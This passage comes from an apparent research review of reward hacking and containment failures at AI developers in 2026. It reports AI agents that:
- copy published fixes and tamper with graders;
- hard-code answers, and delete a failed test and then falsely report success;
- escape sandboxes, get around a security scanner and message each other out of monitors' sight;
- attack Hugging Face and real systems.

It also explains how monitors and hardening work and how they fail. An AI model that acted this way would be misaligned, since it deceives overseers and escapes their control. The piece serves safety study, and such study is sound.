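| Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
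| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |

Rollouts with the first five behaviors passed less often than average, which the team takes as a sign that hardening had reduced the advantage those behaviors gave. Rollouts that retrieved the solution passed more often than average, so retrieval still seemed to help.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because agents may turn to shortcuts mainly when a task is too hard for them. If they tamper with the evaluation software mostly on tasks they would otherwise solve 20% of the time, a pass rate of 41.5% would be a large gain, even though it is below the average for all tasks. Training methods of this kind compare attempts at the same task, so a comparison across tasks cannot show which behaviors training would reinforce. Some of these rollouts may also be legitimate, since programmers often read old commits to understand a project.

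The team then added a monitor that checks each rollout's commands, network use and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and penalizes matches. After each stretch of training, a second agent reads a sample of rollouts, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. When a new trick recurs, the team adds it to the list. Dynalize extended its list of penalties in a similar way.

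The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on three sets of repository bugs. The table gives the result without the monitor first and with it second. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Benchmark | Passed, flagged as hacking | Passed, not flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
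| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 28.6% → 0.6% | 40.2% → 60.5% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer problems overall, as expected if the unmonitored model had been copying some answers. The 20-point rise in unflagged passes probably overstates how much better the monitored model was at repairing software, because that measure excludes every flagged pass, including any the unmonitored model earned honestly.

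The unmonitored run supports part of the team's argument. Its pass rate could stay high while its unflagged passes fell sharply late in training, so in this run the tests stopped measuring honest repair. But the team's claim covers every fixed reward, and this is one reward that failed in one run. For the broader claim, the team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing an imperfect objective and cites Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem shows only that hacking is possible.

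The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program does what was asked. A checker doesn't have to decide every case, since it can reject any submission it cannot verify. Such a checker is possible, though it would reject some legitimate solutions.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the monitor had to keep changing. The team compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so a monitor that kept its original list might have done as well. A third run with that fixed list would have tested this directly.

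In another experiment in the same paper, the team trained models to build web pages, using judges that looked at the code and screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then tried a judge that clicks through each page in a browser and scores what happens. Under that judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. A more capable model might eventually find a way to fool it, but the new reward kept working for as long as the team reported results.

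### Repairs that seem to have held

Before the final run of *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's team addressed more than the commands its agents had used. It removed build logs, leftover patches and caches that might contain the answer, and restricted network access for the whole container. It kept the packages that agents need to rebuild projects offline, which avoided some of the drawbacks that had kept the Qwen team from cutting off the internet. Once its hack agent could find no more exploits, the team began training and kept auditing the rollouts.

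Xiaomi's team measured exploits after the repair. For many of the coding tasks, a grading agent compared 16 attempts at each problem and gave zero reward to any it confirmed had used a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both versions of the model. At 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% would be about 500, enough to reinforce an exploit quickly if the grader had not removed the reward.

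Hardening and grading probably both helped, but the team did not report a full run without the hardening, so nobody can tell how common copying would have been otherwise. The grader's rule covers only leaked and outside answers, so getting a patch past the tests in some other way might not count as a hack.

There is some evidence that this happened. In a smaller comparison, the team trained one policy with the grader and one without it. The policy without the grader increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened input checks or changed evaluation settings, all of which can help a bad repair pass. The policy with the grader wrote smaller patches that stayed closer to the task. The team gives no rates for these behaviors and does not say whether these runs used the cleaned environments. If they did, the behaviors may be displacement, in which the pressure to pass tests led the policy to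 write careless patches instead of copying.

*Maco-RL* reports that in one early run, before the repair, agents copied exposed solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at CodeWorld, a set of feature-building tasks. The attempts that copied made up 42.84% of those that earned any reward, so they were about five times as likely to earn a reward as attempts that did not copy. Training under those conditions would strongly reinforce copying.

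The tasks were also very hard. Before training, another Qwen model tried each task eight times and failed every time on about 83% of them. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that models learn exploits more easily when honest work is rarely rewarded.

The Maco-RL researchers then removed the leaks, but their discussion of reward hacking gives no copying rate for later runs. They do report the result of fixing a different fault. A lenient judge of office tasks had let agents make invalid tool calls, and rewards repeatedly collapsed. After the researchers tightened the checks and ended any attempt that made a malformed call, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. This shows that one repair held for 100 steps, but it doesn't show whether agents kept copying code after the leaks were removed.

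*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the precautions the company Reflection took with its first openly available model. For repository tasks, the system tests the agent's patch in a separate environment, so an agent gains nothing by changing the test software in its own workspace. This prevents a whole family of exploits at once, but not copied fixes or hard-coded answers, because those are in the patch. Reflection also removed later commits and leftover solutions, and used a model to judge each passing submission and give zero reward to those it classified as hacks.

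For its synthetic command-line tasks, Reflection first let the agent and the grader share one environment. It found this setup generally vulnerable to reward hacking, so it separated them. It also gave an adversarial agent a list of known hacks and discarded every task on which that agent could cheat. Discarding a task also removes its other loopholes, so a later policy cannot switch to them.

Reflection's accounts of its repository and command-line tasks do not include a rate of exploits during training, before or after these changes. The missing rate matters because Beam's training used more than 100 million rollouts across all its tasks, enough for even a one-in-10-million exploit to appear about ten times.

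### What a developer's own count can miss

These reports have an advantage over most controlled experiments in which researchers close a loophole and keep training, because the models are large, the tasks resemble those that developers use commercially, and nobody planted the exploits. Qwen's agents, for example, found a way back to GitHub in an environment that engineers had tried to secure.

But the developers also decide what counts as a hack, build the detectors and publish the results. They have more reason to describe problems they solved than fixes that are still failing when they release a model.

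In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team also counted hacks with the same monitor that penalized them during training. It flagged attempted hacks on 1.3% of benchmark problems for the monitored model, compared with 37.8% for the other model. The monitored model's true rate would be about 1.5% if the monitor caught 90% of its hacks, but 13% if it caught only 10%. Wong and colleagues' policies kept cheating while becoming harder for their detectors to recognize, so a monitor may be less accurate on the new model than on the old one. The Qwen team's second agent reduces this risk because it also reads passing rollouts that the monitor did not flag, but it could miss the same tricks.

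Hidden tests would not solve this problem, because a copied fix is usually correct and passes them. A better check would be to have the finished model fix bugs with the network off and all traces of the answers removed. If its pass rate stayed near the unflagged rate in the table, the monitor's count would be more believable.

An outside company, Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for safety and security, did test Beam, but for different shortcuts. Beam could finish each task honestly or by crossing a stated line. One task was a hacking exercise with limits on which systems the model could attack. Beam stayed within those limits in all five attempts when it could finish the exercise that way, but broke them in four of five when that was the only way to finish. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, and none of these tests involved copying a published fix.

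## Reward-hacking rates across released models

Gray Swan's tests of Beam gave very different results depending on whether the model had an honest way to finish. Every reward-hacking rate depends on the test, so two published rates can differ even if the models behave alike. A released model is also frozen, so its rate shows only how often it finds and uses an exploit within a task. Learning whether a failure came back after a developer's fix requires running the same test on successive releases.

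Developers publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged about half as often for higher-severity misaligned behavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison's main strength is that it holds the tasks constant. But the result is a ratio, so a drop from 2% to 1% would look the same as a drop from 0.02% to 0.01%. "Misaligned behavior" also covers more than reward hacking. OpenAI relies mainly on training as a defense and also monitors the model broadly in use. It says the results are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

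### Three tests that cover several releases

Outside researchers have tested many models under identical conditions, but no single test covers the whole period since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through logs and speeding up a program. The models had 15 minutes and no internet access, and every job had an honest solution. A program then searched the record of commands and file accesses for exploits. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes an honest agent about eight steps. It found the grader's index in a neighboring folder and copied the identifiers from there in two steps.

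Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a test by Cursor, which sells coding agents. Cursor tested models on the same bugs from public software projects in both the usual setup and a sealed one, which removed the version history and limited internet access to approved package registries. The number of points a model loses in the sealed setup is an estimate of how much of its usual score came from looking up published fixes.

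Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests models as agents in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. Its main page lists only the newest models. Faisal's news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives figures for several others.

The table lists selected models from three developers, oldest first within each test. The Cursor column covers one benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest effort setting.

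| Model | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026), runs with an exploit | Cursor (2026), points lost when sealed | Gray Swan (December 2026), runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 4.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 9.1 | – |
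| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 4.1% |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | – | – |
| o1 | 6.8% | – | – |
| o3 | 11.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3.4 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 0.8% |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 62.8% |
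| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | – | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 8.0% |

No model in the table has figures from more than one test, so the columns can't be combined into one trend. Opus 4.8's pass rate fell 9.1 points when Cursor sealed the environment, while Opus 5's 14.1% is the share of runs in which Gray Swan judged that the agent had cheated.

In the first column, the models trained most heavily with reinforcement learning to reason at length have the highest rates. The widest gap is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and early training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight into reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, but it is consistent with the before-and-after comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian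 and colleagues.

Only Gray Swan's column includes models from late 2026, and it shows large drops. Anthropic's rate fell by 10 points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This drop is probably real, since the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that interval doesn't distinguish Opus 5.5 from Gemini 4 Neon. Google's drop is harder to interpret because Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from a line of smaller, cheaper models.

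The lowest rates are based on very few instances of cheating. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, a model would get 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean it cheated in one of them. The actual number of runs must be somewhat higher, since 125 runs can't produce GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others, which would matter a lot to anyone whose work resembles that scenario.

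Gray Swan's count also includes behavior other than reward hacking. In one scenario, Faisal writes, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent was careless or overreached, but it did the task it was given. Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself and keeps editorial control, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them.

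### Rates on tasks with no fair way through

Every task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* could be completed honestly, but none in *ImpossibleBench* could, so the rates from *ImpossibleBench* are closer to measuring what a model does when honest work cannot succeed. A model that never cheats on one benchmark could still cheat often on the other.

In *EVILGENIE*, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the fair problems and 44% of the ambiguous ones. Its overall rate would have been much higher if the benchmark had included a few more ambiguous problems.

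Making tasks harder has a similar but milder effect. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has a hard variant of each job, with the same loopholes but up to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models exploited more on the hard variants. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both at zero on the standard jobs, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither of those two increases is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is not due to chance.

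A developer could remove every sign of reward hacking from a standard test and see it return when customers bring harder work, even without a new loophole or further training. Harder tasks also favored exploits during training in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and a model may keep that tendency after its weights are frozen.

### Cheating that changes the score of a capability test

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered reward hacking while trying to measure something else. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. When METR asked the models about these strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users didn't want them, so METR ruled out simple misunderstanding. METR caught o3 reward hacking and saw something similar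 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make this measure imprecise. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

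The choice of scoring can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Suppose a model completes 30% of day-long tasks honestly and passes another 30% by cheating. If the cheated passes count as successes, its success rate on those tasks is 60% and its horizon is longer than a day. If they count as failures, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is shorter than a day. Cheating on the longest tasks, where honest work fails most, has the greatest effect on the estimate.

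The range for Sol shows that OpenAI's models were still cheating on METR's tasks a year after o3, whatever OpenAI had changed in between. However, the range is not a rate of reward hacking, and it can't be compared precisely with the 2025 findings.

### What hardening does to a frozen model

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also measured four defenses, separately and together.

| Defense | Exploit rate |
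|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check on every step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files visible to the agent | 4.1% |
| Grader kept outside the agent's workspace, with strict rules for reading its output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% without the defenses and 82.8% with all four. (The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' standard rates, so it probably includes longer chains of tasks or harder variants.)

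Each defense alone cut the rate by between 20% and 42%. These figures suggest little displacement, because the rate would have barely changed if models had switched to another loophole whenever one was closed. The four cuts add up to more than 100%, so many exploits must have depended on two or more weaknesses at once, such as a visible file and a lenient grader. Most of these models did not find a workaround, at least within 15 minutes.

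The detection rules may have missed some exploits, because they look for known kinds and would not necessarily catch a new one. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had passed found no missed exploits. But if 6% of such runs contained one, which is nearly as high as the rate of exploits before hardening, a sample of 50 would still include none about 5% of the time. The benchmark's author expects hardening to become less effective as models improve, unless the tests keep changing too.

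Cursor found a larger effect. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository bugs, sealing cut the score of Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding tools, which is a reason for caution about the Opus figure. But Composer's drop was the largest in the study, so the company was not simply attacking a rival. Cursor also uses the result to argue for benchmarks built from private code, and it runs one.

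Cursor also had a language model read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. It found that 63% of the successes had retrieved the published fix. Those successes account for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but sealing lowered the score by only 14. The sealed model must therefore have passed roughly three quarters of the problems whose answers it would otherwise have looked up. It may have been able to solve them all along and copied because that was quicker. It may also have remembered some fixes from training, or reached some through the package registries, which Cursor left open, as Xiaomi's agent did when it found its pytest repair in a later release. The sealed score is therefore not a clean measure of honest ability, and some of the 14 lost points may have come from honest work that needed online documentation.

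*Coding or Cheating?* removed the answer from the environment entirely. Its 20 tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The environment had no network access, no later commits and no leftover objects in the version history, and the agents could read files but not change them. Nine models each tried every task three times, and nearly all of them looked for the answer anyway.

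The agents widened their searches as they found nothing in each place. Typically an agent tried the problem honestly and got stuck. It then checked the project's history for later commits, examined the raw storage underneath that history, and finally searched the rest of the disk for newer copies of the code or hidden tests. This is displacement within a single attempt, with no change to the model's weights. It is also the clearest case in which hardening kept the searches from succeeding but did not stop agents from searching.

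The study's most severe category may include innocent actions, such as listing the installed libraries, which a programmer might do to see what a project can use. The study deliberately used tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking, and attempts were rare on the easier ones, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. The paper attributes the searches to training in environments that leaked answers, and considers them a learned shortcut rather than "a sign of intelligence." Models from different companies ran similar sequences of commands, which fits that explanation but would also fit if they had all learned the same standard way to investigate a software project.

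### Telling released models not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models with and without an instruction not to cheat. Each of the 23 hacking exercises required the model to recover a secret text. Without any instruction about cheating, models cheated in 37.1% of their passes, by searching the internet for published solutions or looking for the secret in the system that ran the test. Excluding these passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

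A prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had cheated passes under it, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. This shift may be displacement, but it could also occur without any model switching methods. If the prompt had nearly stopped the web searches and only halved the probing, probing would make up a larger share of the remaining cheating.

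The prompt seemed to increase cheating in four models. The overall fall in cheating can't be due to chance, but some of these increases could be. The 1,518 transcripts work out to one attempt per model, task and prompt, so a single task moves a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points.

As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noted, someone deploying a model won't know which exploits to forbid. To study this problem, Efroni (2026) planted exploits in command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, so that a program could detect their use without a human or language model as judge. He then varied how much the prompt revealed about them. When the prompt mentions the exploit, the experiment tests whether the model obeys a specific rule; otherwise, it tests whether a general instruction also prevents exploits the prompt's writer never thought of. The program reliably detects only the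 planted exploits, so it can miss others that a model finds.

### Reading a low rate

A model's reward-hacking rate may fall because it exploits less, because the test no longer catches its exploits, or because it recognizes the test and behaves differently there. Gray Swan's private scenarios and Cursor's sealed runs are better evidence for the first explanation than a developer's own count, since neither relies on a monitor used in training.

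Differences in detection alone can produce large gaps in measured cheating rates. Kouremetis contrasts his 37.1% with earlier checks of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in which the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The models, internet access and denominators all differ, so the jump from 0.3% to 37.1% is not evidence that cheating rose a hundredfold. But a developer could get a reassuringly low rate by using the older checks.

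Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's reward-hacking rate. People usually worry about a lower rate, where a model behaves well because it suspects someone is watching. Jain describes a case that points toward a higher one. An agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, could not reproduce it because the test machine had a newer version without the bug. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise reports models that noticed they were in a benchmark and kept searching for the answer. Anthropic's "Hacker Opus" had cheated mainly where it could see a grader, so a drop in its rate on an obvious test might even understate its improvement elsewhere.

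*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. In one session the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the integration tests were converted. Nobody was scoring these sessions, so most of this behavior is not reward hacking in the strict sense. But misrepresenting success, like tampering with a test, makes software appear to work when the work has not been done.

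### A rate that rose between releases

In Cursor's test, Anthropic's Opus line comes closest to showing a failure that returns across releases. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks when sealed off from the answers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3 points at its maximum setting, and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with access to the answers, but only 6.0 points higher when both were sealed, so about 60% of the apparent progress came from looking up answers. Opus 4.8's loss also grew with effort, from 3.8 points at its "high" setting to 9.1 at its maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps and no such escalation.

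The two tests don't support the conclusion that Anthropic fixed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reward hacking by the 4.5 generation and then saw it return in Opus 4.8. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* had no internet access, so it could not have recorded the web lookups that made up most of Opus 4.8's copying. Claude Opus 4.5 may have been just as ready to look up a fix but had no way to do so, or Opus 4.8 may have been better at finding one. Jain's finding that models attempted more hacks when told to keep working without stopping suggests that persistence matters too.

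A loophole that had already been fixed reappeared in Cursor's results, though because of the test more than the model. By early 2026, the maintainers of SWE-bench, the benchmark family these tasks come from, had removed later commits from their environments. Cursor used copies that predated this change, so agents could still search the commit history for the fix, and Opus 4.8 did so in 9% of its attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Updating the copies would have prevented this, but agents could still have found the fix on the public web, as they did in 57% of attempts.

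## Repeated containment failures at AI developers in 2026

Cursor's usual setup allowed access to the public web, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet several times from environments where OpenAI had meant to block access. OpenAI changed its safeguards after discovering these incidents and paused training twice. Its reports are an unusually full public record of a leading developer's fixes and what followed them.

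### A long-running model, paused and restored

The first case involves a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the model kept trying when it met restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The public contest it was working on called for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer it worked on, and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that step. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions, and the model found a way around the scanner. This was displacement within a single task, with no developer involved between the block and the workaround.

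OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The team then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and the team judged all of what the safeguards missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Because the replay covered known failures, those weeks of use are better evidence that the fix held, but OpenAI does not say how many sessions they included.

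### The cleanup of July 5

On the day it published that account, OpenAI discovered that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The trouble had started in May, when the company began training several research models, mostly without internet access or any means for agents to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message that one agent left for others to May 12, and the first unintended internet access to May 26. Both went through an internal service that supplies software packages.

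On July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked that service out. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' message board. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. OpenAI's timeline lists the completed rebuild under July 8, along with the agents' return to the internet and a new message board, both by new means.

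Judged by the result, the same failure came back within three days. However, the engineers who made the repair were dealing with an outage. An internal team had seen some of the messages and internet use in late May, but the people leading the July response did not know how significant these were. They therefore never tried to stop the agents from communicating, and the service kept its own connection to the internet. This fits the narrow-patch explanation, but it is weaker evidence about what agents would do against a fix designed to contain them.

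The agents then broke into Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. They also worked their way into OpenAI's own research systems until July 19, and a security alert there finally led staff to them.

### Why the agents kept going

The agents were supposed to be solving ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in training.

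Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, and they spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack, and that the main motive METR found was to learn how the scorer worked.

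According to OpenAI, the agents did this because they had read the benchmark's public paper and code, which describe a second check on whether an answer came from exploiting the intended flaw. Most agents already had the answer but reasoned that it would not count. OpenAI's own version of the scorer had no such check, so the days of hacking did not raise their scores.

This case is the best evidence so far that a model was still pursuing a result. The agents had a working exploit that nobody had closed, but they kept looking for others because they expected it to fail. Extra reward can't explain this, since there was none to earn, but training may still have encouraged the habit. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their environments increasingly often as the run went on. It also found that training had reinforced this probing, which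 it says may have contributed to the attack.

The evidence about the agents' motives has limits because it comes largely from what they wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only July 7 to 13. That period begins after the July 5 cleanup, so the investigation can't show much about how the cleanup changed the agents' behavior.

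Some observers put more weight on OpenAI's own lapses. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's findings partly support this view. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

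### August's changes and September's escape

OpenAI's response in August was much broader than the July cleanup. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and kept its largest planned run on hold. It began requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It also expanded its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September 3, includes tests of whether the new model declines to use a planted exploit on hard ExploitGym problems and whether agents communicate in unplanned ways. These tests work like the regression tests that Stone recommends for software.

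On September 20, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access during training. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. As in July, a supposedly closed environment had a way out, but the route was new. The model was probably new too, since OpenAI had quarantined the weights of the model behind the July attack. The August changes seem to have made detection much faster without closing every gap. The failed shutdown was a separate fault in one of the safeguards.

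A few days later, OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents searching federal websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. These incidents were found late but happened in the same season as the Hugging Face attack, so they are not evidence that the August changes failed.

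Condon also reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models on September 25, within hours of that disclosure. OpenAI later linked the pause to the escape instead and said it lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on September 20.

Late in September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.1 had not escaped from anything, so this was the same failure only if the July and September agents shared a learned tendency to overstep. Missing OpenAI's target does not show that GPT-6.1 overstepped more than earlier models did.

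### After the second pause

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. Before the restart, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes, much as Xiaomi had done with its hack agent. According to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, reach the live internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding it from the monitors.

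After two rounds of repairs, the research systems could still produce the July failures in several ways, which supports the view that such systems contain many separate faults. One flaw came from a mistake in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. It also reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

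OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two weaknesses that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The comparison with GPT-6 does not show how much OpenAI improved on the withheld model, but it does show that honest reporting had not returned to its September level.

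### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the tests. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the model. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, the Claude models did not have to get past a barrier to go online.

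Anthropic announced its changes on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They include real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also reports that the company set new rules for outside testers and reassigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security.

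In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation. It still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents, but it no longer accepts that Claude attacked real targets simply because it thought they were part of a simulation. It also says it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, but hints that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to continue.

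A misconfigured test can explain how Claude got online, but not why it continued once it was there. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic found no single cause in training. Its models sometimes interpreted evidence to suit the task during reinforcement learning, but they did not do so more often as training went on, so the company doubts that its environments directly encourage this. OpenAI's records of its agents' probing show the opposite trend, although the two companies measured different behavior.

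The September report also describes a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. All four came from tests by the same partner before the August 31 changes, so they are repeated results of one unnoticed fault and don't show whether a failure returns after a fix. Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case is more informative because it puts several models through the same test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

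### How much the incidents can support

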